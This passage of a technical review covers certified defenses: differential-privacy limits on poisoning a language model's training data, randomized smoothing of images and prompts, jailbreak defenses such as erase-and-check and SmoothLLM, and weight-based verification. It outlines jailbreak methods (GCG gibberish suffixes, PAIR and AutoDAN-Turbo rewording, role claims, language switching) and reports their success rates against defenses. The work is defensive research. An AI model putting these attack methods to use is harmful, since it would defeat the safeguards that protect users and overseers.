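A limit on the influence of one record also limits the influence of several, a property called group privacy. The clean dataset can be turned into the poisoned one by changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a behavior by at most e^ε, plus the allowance δ, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε), plus an allowance of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives this bound as a lemma.

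*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same reasoning to bound what a poisoner can achieve. When δ is zero, an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records to reduce some measure of its distance from its goal, averaged over the noise, by a factor of τ. With ε = 2, a hundredfold reduction requires changing at least three records.

VaultGemma has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. Suppose clean training would produce some harmful behavior with a probability of one in a million. One poisoned sequence can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million. The upper bound is about 400 in a million for three poisoned sequences and 16% for six. For seven, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

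Nobody could train enough models to confirm that clean training produces the behavior with a probability of one in a million, but a smaller probability would not improve the guarantee much. Even if clean training could never produce the behavior, the δ term alone would reach 46% at 12 poisoned sequences and exceed 100% at 13.

The guarantee is even weaker when measured in documents rather than sequences. Sinha and colleagues explain that the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and that each copy counts separately. One short poisoned document could thus use up the entire guarantee for a one-in-a-million behavior. Replacing a genuine sequence counts as two changes under their definition, so the limit of six insertions becomes three replacements. They also packed documents into sequences after sampling, so inserting one document could shift the contents of other sequences,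 and those shifts would count as further changes.

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would fill at least 410 sequences, for which the multiplier is e^820, or about 10^356. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior below one half, ε would have to be about 0.03 or less.

These limits use only the published values of ε and δ. Analyzing DP-SGD with all k poisoned sequences together can give a tighter bound, and real attacks may need more poisoned sequences than the bound suggests. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks on small models did much less damage than the theory permits. Jagielski and colleagues designed stronger attacks on image classifiers and showed that the true ε was at least about a tenth of the proved value. If the same were true of VaultGemma, the limit of six sequences could rise to about 65 at most, still far fewer than 410.

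## Randomized smoothing of images and prompts

Differential privacy adds noise during training, while randomized smoothing adds it to a finished model's input so that no small change to the input can alter the answer. An early smoothing certificate relied on inequalities from differential privacy, but the adversary in smoothing tampers with the image or prompt that the model receives rather than the training data.

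### How noise certifies a prediction

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It works with any image classifier.

1. Make many copies of the image, and add an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every color value in every copy.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

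Let p₁ be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The vote then provably stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the certified radius r is 1.16. If color values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move a single value across its whole range or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

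The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An adversary who shifts the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. We know only that the classifier gives the original answer on a share p₁ of the original cloud, so we have to assume that its other answers lie in the worst possible place. That place is beyond a flat cut through the cloud, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p₁) from the original image in the direction of the shift. If the shift is shorter than this distance, the center of the cloud stays on the near side of the cut, so more than half of the copies still get the original answer.

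As in DP-SGD, only the noise along one direction matters, so the input dimension d does not appear in the formula. The proof, unlike certificates that bound a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights, assumes nothing about the classifier, so the parameter count N does not appear either. Cohen and colleagues also show that knowing only p₁ and p₂ is not enough to certify a larger radius.

The certificate covers the vote, not the underlying classifier, which an attacker may still fool on the original image. The classifier must also work on very noisy images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, compared with certified radii of around 1.

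### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of copies sampled also caps the certified radius. If all T copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p₁ is 0.001^(1/T). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This cap applies even to a classifier that always gives the same answer, whose true radius is unlimited. The cap is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

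Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, certifying one image with a ResNet-50 network took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with a vote of 100 copies, but the method gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An adversary can force this outcome by choosing a change within the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even.

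The formula does not include N, but every copy needs a full pass through the model, and the computation per pass grows roughly in proportion to N. Certifying one yes-or-no judgment by Qwen3-8B on a 1,000-token prompt would require processing 100 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, and a model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 100 times as many operations. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) points out that the usual ways to make a model more efficient, such as removing weights or storing them less precisely, produce a different model, to which the original guarantee may not apply.

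### Where dimension returns

The radius is an ℓ2 length, but the ℓ∞ norm better describes the many attacks that change every color value slightly. An ℓ2 radius of r certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For the 224 by 224 image, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of 0.66/255 in each value, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

The ℓq norm is the q-th root of the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power q. Norms with q above 2 lie between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and their certified radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/q). For the same image, the divisor is about 20 when q = 4.

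A different kind of noise would not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at this rate for a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that for noise to certify a given ℓ∞ radius with every classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image.

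Researchers often test attacks that change each color value by up to 8/255. Certifying a 224 by 224 image against these attacks requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a color value.

Higher resolution partly makes up for this loss because, as Cohen and colleagues note, larger versions of the same picture stay recognizable under more noise. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 replaces each pixel with 16. If those 16 are nearly identical, averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so a classifier that does so can tolerate four times as large a σ. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, as does √d, so the redundant pixels leave the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks when σ has to stay fixed, for example because the classifier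 relies on fine detail that more noise would destroy.

Kumari and colleagues describe double sampling, which also measures how the classifier behaves under a second noise distribution. With this extra information, the method can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d for some classifiers, but it requires more sampling.

### The 5/√d bound

Some papers report that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues' formula. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, quote a bound of this kind, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021. For continuous noise that is symmetric about zero, the radius is less than

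(5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p₁/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the length that the noise stays below with probability p.

There is no contradiction, because the second factor also depends on d. The length of normally distributed noise is close to σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. At d = 150,528 and p₁ = 0.999, its length stays below 390σ with the required probability, and the bound is 5.03σ. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of 3.09σ, which is below the bound. In the graph that Xia and colleagues use to show the decline, the radius shrinks because they set σ to 1/√d, which falls as d grows.

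### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues propose dual smoothing as a remedy. They split the image into two interleaved halves by taking the pixels on opposite diagonals of every 2 by 2 block. They then add noise to each half, classify the halves separately and average the two sets of vote shares. If p and p′ are the lower limits on the top answer's probability in the two halves, the certified radius is

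(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(p′)).

When p and p′ are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius for the same σ and probability. The radius is larger because an adversary must overturn the average of two votes. The smallest change that does this is spread evenly over both halves, and the lengths of the two parts combine by the Pythagorean theorem.

The method still depends on dimension. Its upper bound replaces the 1/√d in Wu and colleagues' bound with 1/√(d/2) + 1/√(d/2), which falls at the same rate as d grows. Ordinary smoothing can in principle match the factor of √2. If neighboring pixels are nearly identical, a classifier can average them in pairs and tolerate √2 times as much noise, which gives √2 times the radius.

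Dual smoothing, which splits the image in two, raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 48.4% to 52.0%, with σ reduced by a factor of √2 to keep the radius comparable. Each certificate takes 100,000 noisy copies of each half, twice the usual number.

Combining dual smoothing with a program that removes noise gave a larger gain, from 46.2% to 53.4%. However, the proof does not cover that experiment, because it requires the prediction for each half to depend on that half alone, and Xia and colleagues put the noisy halves back together before removing the noise. They argue that an attack aimed at the classifier would have little influence on the noise removal. That may be true of existing attacks, but a certificate has to hold for every attack within the radius.

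### Denoising with diffusion models

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. Diffusion models are already trained to remove noise, because they generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The certificate still holds because the smoothing proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the diffusion model can be treated as part of the classifier.

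The only adjustment is to match the noise levels. A diffusion model is trained to denoise mixtures of √a parts image and √(1 − a) parts noise, where a depends on the step. For noise of standard deviation σ, the right step satisfies (1 − a)/a = σ², and scaling the noisy copy by √a makes it match the model's training inputs at that step.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per copy, instead of the hundreds of times it would take to generate an image. This saves time, and the classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. Each further step adds fresh random noise, which can only destroy information about the original image, and the model starts generating new content in its place. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which used the same diffusion model and classifier, also found that the randomness of extra denoising steps lowered accuracy on unattacked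 images.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, as Carlini and colleagues report it.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

Diffusion denoising performs much better at small radii and much worse at a radius of 3. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, compared with about 25 million for ResNet-50. Running so many copies through these models takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 per certificate.

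Much of the improvement seems to come from the classifier. Xia and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing with the same diffusion model but used ResNet-50 as the classifier, and certified only 46.2% of images at a radius of 0.5. The two experiments also differed in their test images and number of copies, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points. The larger classifier is also more accurate on clean images, at 88.6%. So certificates can improve as models get larger, if the developer has enough compute to run the passes.

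### Hiding most of a prompt

For prompts, randomized smoothing hides some tokens at random instead of adding normally distributed noise, because tokens come from a fixed set of symbols and can't be changed slightly. Suppose a prompt has L tokens and a classifier decides whether the model should refuse it. Smoothing makes copies of the prompt, each of which keeps k randomly chosen tokens and hides the rest. The classifier judges every copy, and the final decision is the one it makes for the majority of copies.

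Now let an adversary replace m of the tokens. The probability that a copy keeps none of them is

ρ = C(L − m, k)/C(L, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In such a copy, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen in the original prompt and gives the same answer. The replacements can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most 1 − ρ. At worst, the top answer loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the vote is safe if

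p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − ρ).

If the only answers are "refuse" and "allow", then p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the condition becomes p₁ > 3/2 − ρ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half, which means most copies must miss all of the adversary's tokens.

If an adversary replaces 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt, then with k = 10, ρ is 0.34 and nothing can be certified, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. With k = 5, ρ is 0.587, and certification requires at least 91.3% of copies to get the same label. The largest workable k is 6, which requires 97.3% agreement. The classifier must therefore recognize a harmful 200-token request from six tokens or fewer.

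Neither the number of parameters nor the vocabulary size appears in this guarantee. The adversary's choice of tokens makes no difference, because the proof concerns only copies that hide those tokens. Prompt length matters because it affects the share of tokens kept. As a rule of thumb, this share times the number of replacements must stay below 0.69. If k stays the same, a longer prompt can tolerate more replacements, but the classifier sees a smaller share of the prompt.

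### A masking certificate for Llama 3

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied token masking to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They left the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the system instructions, unmasked in every copy, and fine-tuned the model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text. They report that with 70% of the tokens kept, the certified radius averaged about 15 edits and accuracy barely fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

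Those certificates are invalid because the theorem requires p₁ − p₂ to exceed 1 − 2ρ, while the proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1. Under the correct condition, certifying even a single edit requires keeping fewer than half of the tokens. The second column of the table gives the largest number of edits that even a unanimous vote could certify. The other figures are from Cheng and colleagues.

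| Share of tokens kept | Most edits a vote could certify | Median edits reported | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

With 100,000 copies and 70% of the tokens kept, even the mistaken condition would allow at most seven edits, so it would not produce the average of 15. The proof also compares the two prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted ones, which would shift every later token.

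The defense may still work well against known attacks. One such attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of gibberish that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Cheng and colleagues report that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with the defense, though this test result is not a guarantee. Computing the certificates took about 450 GPU-hours.

*CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed for smoothing language models and to certify larger radii. It filters the prompt first and computes the radius on the filtered text, so the radius covers only changes to that text. Protecting the original prompt also requires a proof that one edit to it cannot change the filtered text in many places.

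### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check erases tokens from the prompt in many ways, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. It needs no random sampling. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says the method guarantees that an attack up to a certain strength cannot get a harmful prompt labeled safe.

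If the adversary adds at most m tokens to a harmful request, and the method checks every version of the prompt with up to m tokens erased, then one of those versions is the original request. The method therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request on its own. This guarantee holds no matter how the adversary chose the tokens. However, it depends on the filter's accuracy, and it does not prevent a harmless prompt from being rejected when the filter flags one of its shortened versions.

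Longer prompts can take more computation to check, depending on where the adversary can add tokens. Guarding against up to 20 added tokens takes 21 checks if they are all at the end of the prompt. It takes about 4,200 checks if they form a single block anywhere in a 220-token prompt, and about 10^28 if they can be scattered throughout it. A practical guarantee therefore has to restrict where the adversary can insert text.

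Lin and colleagues tested erase-and-check on three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5) and on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GCG never succeeded against it on Vicuna or Llama 2, but succeeded 10.3% of the time on Qwen2.5. The many checks also made the models less useful. On Vicuna, the share of ordinary instructions the model followed correctly fell from 38.1% to 19.3%.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

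SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model complies. The idea is that the gibberish strings that GCG finds are brittle, so a few random typos should stop them from working. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents the method along with a certificate.

The certificate is based on an assumption about this brittleness, namely that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. Under that assumption, it can be used to calculate how often the vote will block the attack. This differs from limiting what the adversary may change, because an adversary who knows about the defense can look for a string that survives typos, which the certificate does not cover.

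In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and found that it does not hold. As they changed more characters, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell quickly at first, then leveled off. In their fitted curves, the rate never drops below 1.3% when the changed characters are scattered, or 4.3% when they are consecutive.

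They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with some small probability. In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defense changes 24 at random in each copy. They set k to 6 and assume that an attack with that many changes or more still succeeds 5% of the time. The string gets six or more changes in about 98% of copies, so each copy blocks the attack at least 93% of the time. By their formula, a vote of three copies blocks the attack more than 95% of the time, and a vote of ten blocks it more than 99.9% of the time.

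Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate the 5% from the average success rate over many attacks, but in the formula it is the chance that one particular attack survives in each copy. If 5% of attack strings survive almost any set of typos and the rest never do, the average is the same, but the defense fails against those strings however many copies vote. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the defense.

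Lin and colleagues' own method adds a step between the random changes and the vote, in which it repairs each copy by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. Their theorem covers all defenses of this type. If a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/φ)/(2T)),

then a vote of T copies refuses with probability at least 1 − φ. With ten copies and φ = 5%, the model must refuse on at least 88.7% of copies. With ten copies, the theorem can never guarantee more than 99.3%, because the required refusal rate would exceed 1.

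The theorem takes the refusal rate for single copies as given, but attackers try to lower that rate. Without a lower limit on it that holds for all attacks, the theorem describes how voting improves a defense that already works most of the time, but doesn't limit what an adversary can achieve.

### Reworded requests

An adversary can rewrite a request as a story, claim to be a security expert or switch to another language instead of adding gibberish. PAIR automates this by having a second language model rephrase the request until the target complies, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several such strategies. The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for Vicuna under attacks prepared against the undefended model.

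| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, its success rate rose to 12% against erase-and-check, 60% against SmoothLLM and 22% against Lin and colleagues' method.

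None of these guarantees covers rewording. A masking certificate assumes a limited number of replaced tokens, but a complete rewrite replaces nearly all of them. Every copy then contains some of the adversary's text, so ρ is zero. Erase-and-check works only if erasing the added tokens leaves the original request, which a paraphrase doesn't contain. SmoothLLM's certificates assume that changing a few characters breaks the attack string, but a fluent paraphrase still makes sense with a few typos.

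A larger edit budget would not guarantee robustness to rewording, because the number of edits does not measure how much the meaning changes. Two requests for the same dangerous instructions may have no words in common, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A certificate against rewording would need a definition of which prompts have the same meaning and a proof that covers all of them, and counting edits provides neither.

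## Certificates computed from the network's weights

Randomized smoothing runs a model thousands of times for each certificate and uses only its outputs. Other methods calculate certificates from the model's weights, so they need no sampling, and an unlucky sample can't make a certificate wrong. Lipschitz certificates use a single upper bound on how fast the output can change anywhere. Bound propagation tracks a small region of inputs through the network one layer at a time. The bounds from both methods can become exponentially looser as networks get deeper.

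### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a classifier outputs one number, and the number's sign determines the predicted class. If the number is 10 for some image and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 5, an adversary must change the image by at least 2 to bring the number to zero. The certified radius is therefore the margin, here 10, divided by the bound on the Lipschitz constant. With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the top class's score and a rival's, and the certificate uses the smallest radius over all rivals.

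The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so the standard method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the bounds. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases distances.

If each of 32 layers has spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. A margin of 10 then gives a radius of 0.0000000023, while changing one color value by a single brightness step moves the input by 0.004. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but too loose to rule out anything of interest.

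Shrinking the weights doesn't help. Halving all of them lowers the bound to 1, but in a ReLU network without constant terms it also divides the margin by 2^32, which leaves the radius unchanged.

The product can also greatly overestimate how much a network stretches distances. Suppose every odd layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and every even layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the bound for 32 layers is still 4.3 billion. But each even layer undoes the one before it, so the whole network doesn't stretch distances.

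### Keeping the product at 1

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Its spectral norm is exactly 1, so the product of the layers' norms stays at 1 however deep or wide the network is, and the formula for the radius does not include the number of parameters, N. Cancellation between layers also loosens the bound little, because no matrix shrinks vectors that another could stretch. The drawback is that two images a distance of 1 apart can never have outputs more than 1 apart, which makes it harder to classify images accurately.

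Training orthogonal matrices is difficult because an ordinary gradient step destroys the property. Earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at each step, which took expensive operations such as matrix inversion. Most of the resulting networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached 2 billion by updating each orthogonal matrix X directly:

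1. Compute the gradient and remove the part that would make X stop being orthogonal.
2. Convert the rest into a small matrix A in which every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.
3. Multiply X by the exponential of A, which is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on.

The exponential of a matrix of this kind is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A contains a single angle, and its exponential is a rotation by that angle. Multiplying two orthogonal matrices gives another orthogonal matrix, so X stays orthogonal.

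Computing the full exponential is slow, but large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of its series are enough. LipNeXt stops at the A² term when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. By direct calculation, the truncated series then stretches any direction by less than one part in a million per update. To keep these errors from building up, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

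Image networks usually combine neighboring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel (one of the numbers stored at every pixel) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign.

LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel in each block, with equal numbers moving in each of the four directions. Values that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%.

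LipNeXt also saves time by avoiding convolution. BRONet, an earlier orthogonal network with 86 million parameters, computes its convolutions through Fourier transforms and took 10.5 minutes per pass through ImageNet. LipNeXt, with a billion parameters, took 8.9 minutes.

### What a billion parameters add

The table gives the ImageNet results in percent. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii, and 0.14 stands for 36/255.

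| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (radius 1 model) | Certified at radius 1 | Clean accuracy (radius 0.14 model) | Certified at radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
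| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At radius 1, the largest model certifies 8 percentage points more images than LiResNet, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. At the smaller radius, it certifies only half a percentage point more images than the BRONet trained on extra generated images.

Smoothing still certifies far more images at radius 1, up to 54.3% with diffusion denoising. But a LipNeXt certificate takes one pass through the network, while smoothing takes 10,000 or more, and it applies to the network's own answer rather than to a vote over noisy copies of the image.

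To study scaling, Hu and colleagues trained models on 400 of the ImageNet classes. They doubled the parameter count with each row of the next table, either by widening a 32-layer network or by deepening one of width 2,048. The figures are clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at radius 1, in percent.

| Parameters | Width, with 32 layers | Result | Layers, at width 2,048 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
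| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Widening the network adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy per doubling, with no sign of leveling off. At that rate, raising it from 30% to 60% would take about 17 more doublings, or over 100 trillion parameters. Adding layers beyond 32 barely improves certified accuracy.

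A third comparison varied the depth while holding the size at a billion parameters. Certified accuracy was 28.6% with 8 layers, 29.2% with 16, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. The 128-layer network has the same depth and width as the one in the bottom right of the table, which reached only 26.8%. The paper doesn't explain this two-point gap, so small differences between single runs may mean little.

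Larger models also need more data. On CIFAR10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images added to the training data, going from 256 million to 512 million parameters improved both accuracies.

### Why attention resists a global bound

LipNeXt has no attention layers, because attention multiplies parts of its input by each other and therefore has no single Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

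In a simple example, two tokens are represented by single numbers, h and t. To update the first token, attention multiplies h by each token's number, which gives scores of h² and ht. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to its score. The output is the weighted average of h and t.

When t is 100 and h is 0, both scores are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 50. Raising h to 0.01 raises the second score to 1 and the second token's weight to 73%, so the output rises to 73. The output has moved 2,300 times as far as the input. When t is 1,000, changing h from 0 to 0.001 moves the output 231,000 times as far as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as t increases.

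Language models normalize each vector before attention, which caps its length and makes the combined bound finite. But normalization divides by the spread of the vector's coordinates, so it can stretch differences between vectors whose coordinates are all nearly equal. With the usual constant of 10⁻⁵ added to the variance to prevent division by zero, it can stretch them by a factor of up to 316. Two normalization steps can therefore multiply the bound by 100,000, and a language model has dozens.

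Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that building attention with a small Lipschitz constant would damage the model, because it would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many step-by-step tasks require. They add that the constant measures distances between embeddings, while the inputs that matter are strings of tokens.

### Following a region through the network

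Unlike a global Lipschitz constant, which must cover the worst input anywhere, bound propagation computes limits on the output only over a region around one input, such as every image whose color values differ from the original by at most 2/255. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, the answer cannot change within that region.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by lower limits and negative weights by upper limits, then adds the results. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it doesn't track relationships between the numbers.

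*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so interval propagation puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, so the computed interval is twice as wide as it should be. Interval propagation allows y₁ and y₂ to both equal 2, which is impossible because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

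CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this by working backward from the output. It replaces the sum y₁ + y₂ with (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) and simplifies to 2x₁ before using the limits on x₁.

The difference can grow exponentially with depth. If a network applies the same two formulas 32 times, the interval doubles at every layer and ends at about ±4.3 billion, while the true range doubles only at every other layer and ends at ±65,536. CROWN would compute the true range exactly, because the network contains only sums and differences.

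Activation functions make CROWN inexact too. If a ReLU's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the ReLU acts as a linear function and CROWN represents it exactly. If the input could have either sign, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input between −2 and 2, the upper line rises from 0 to 2, so at an input of 0 it gives 1, while the true output is 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. A refinement called α-CROWN reduces it by adjusting the slope of the lower line for each neuron.

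### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose to settle a question, a verifier can split it into cases. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and handles positive and negative inputs separately. In each case that ReLU is linear, so the limits tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

This branch-and-bound procedure eventually gives a definite answer for a ReLU network, but 50 undecided neurons can produce up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. A 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Without splitting, CROWN runs in polynomial time but sometimes returns "unknown."

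Memory is another obstacle, because standard programs keep all the weights and CROWN's coefficient matrices on one graphics processor (GPU). Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to divide them between two GPUs.

The first technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. It cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with one very wide layer, but the implementation falls back on interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds. On handwritten-digit classifiers, the final bounds matched those computed on a single GPU for a two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 for four layers and 792 for six.

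The second technique stores each layer's weights in pieces and assembles them only when the calculation reaches that layer. It produced the same limits as the single-GPU calculation and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

Neither way of saving memory helps much with branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up most of the memory. Every case needs its own slopes. For the six-layer digit classifier, dividing the weights saved nothing, since they take up only 1.5 MB and the slopes take up about 1.5 GB.

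The same kind of storage would be enormous for a language model. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 feed-forward units in each of 36 layers. One slope per unit for each token of a 1,000-token prompt comes to 442 million numbers. At four bytes per number, a batch of 4,096 cases would take about 7 TB. α-CROWN would need more than this because it uses several slopes per neuron.

### The 2026 verification competition

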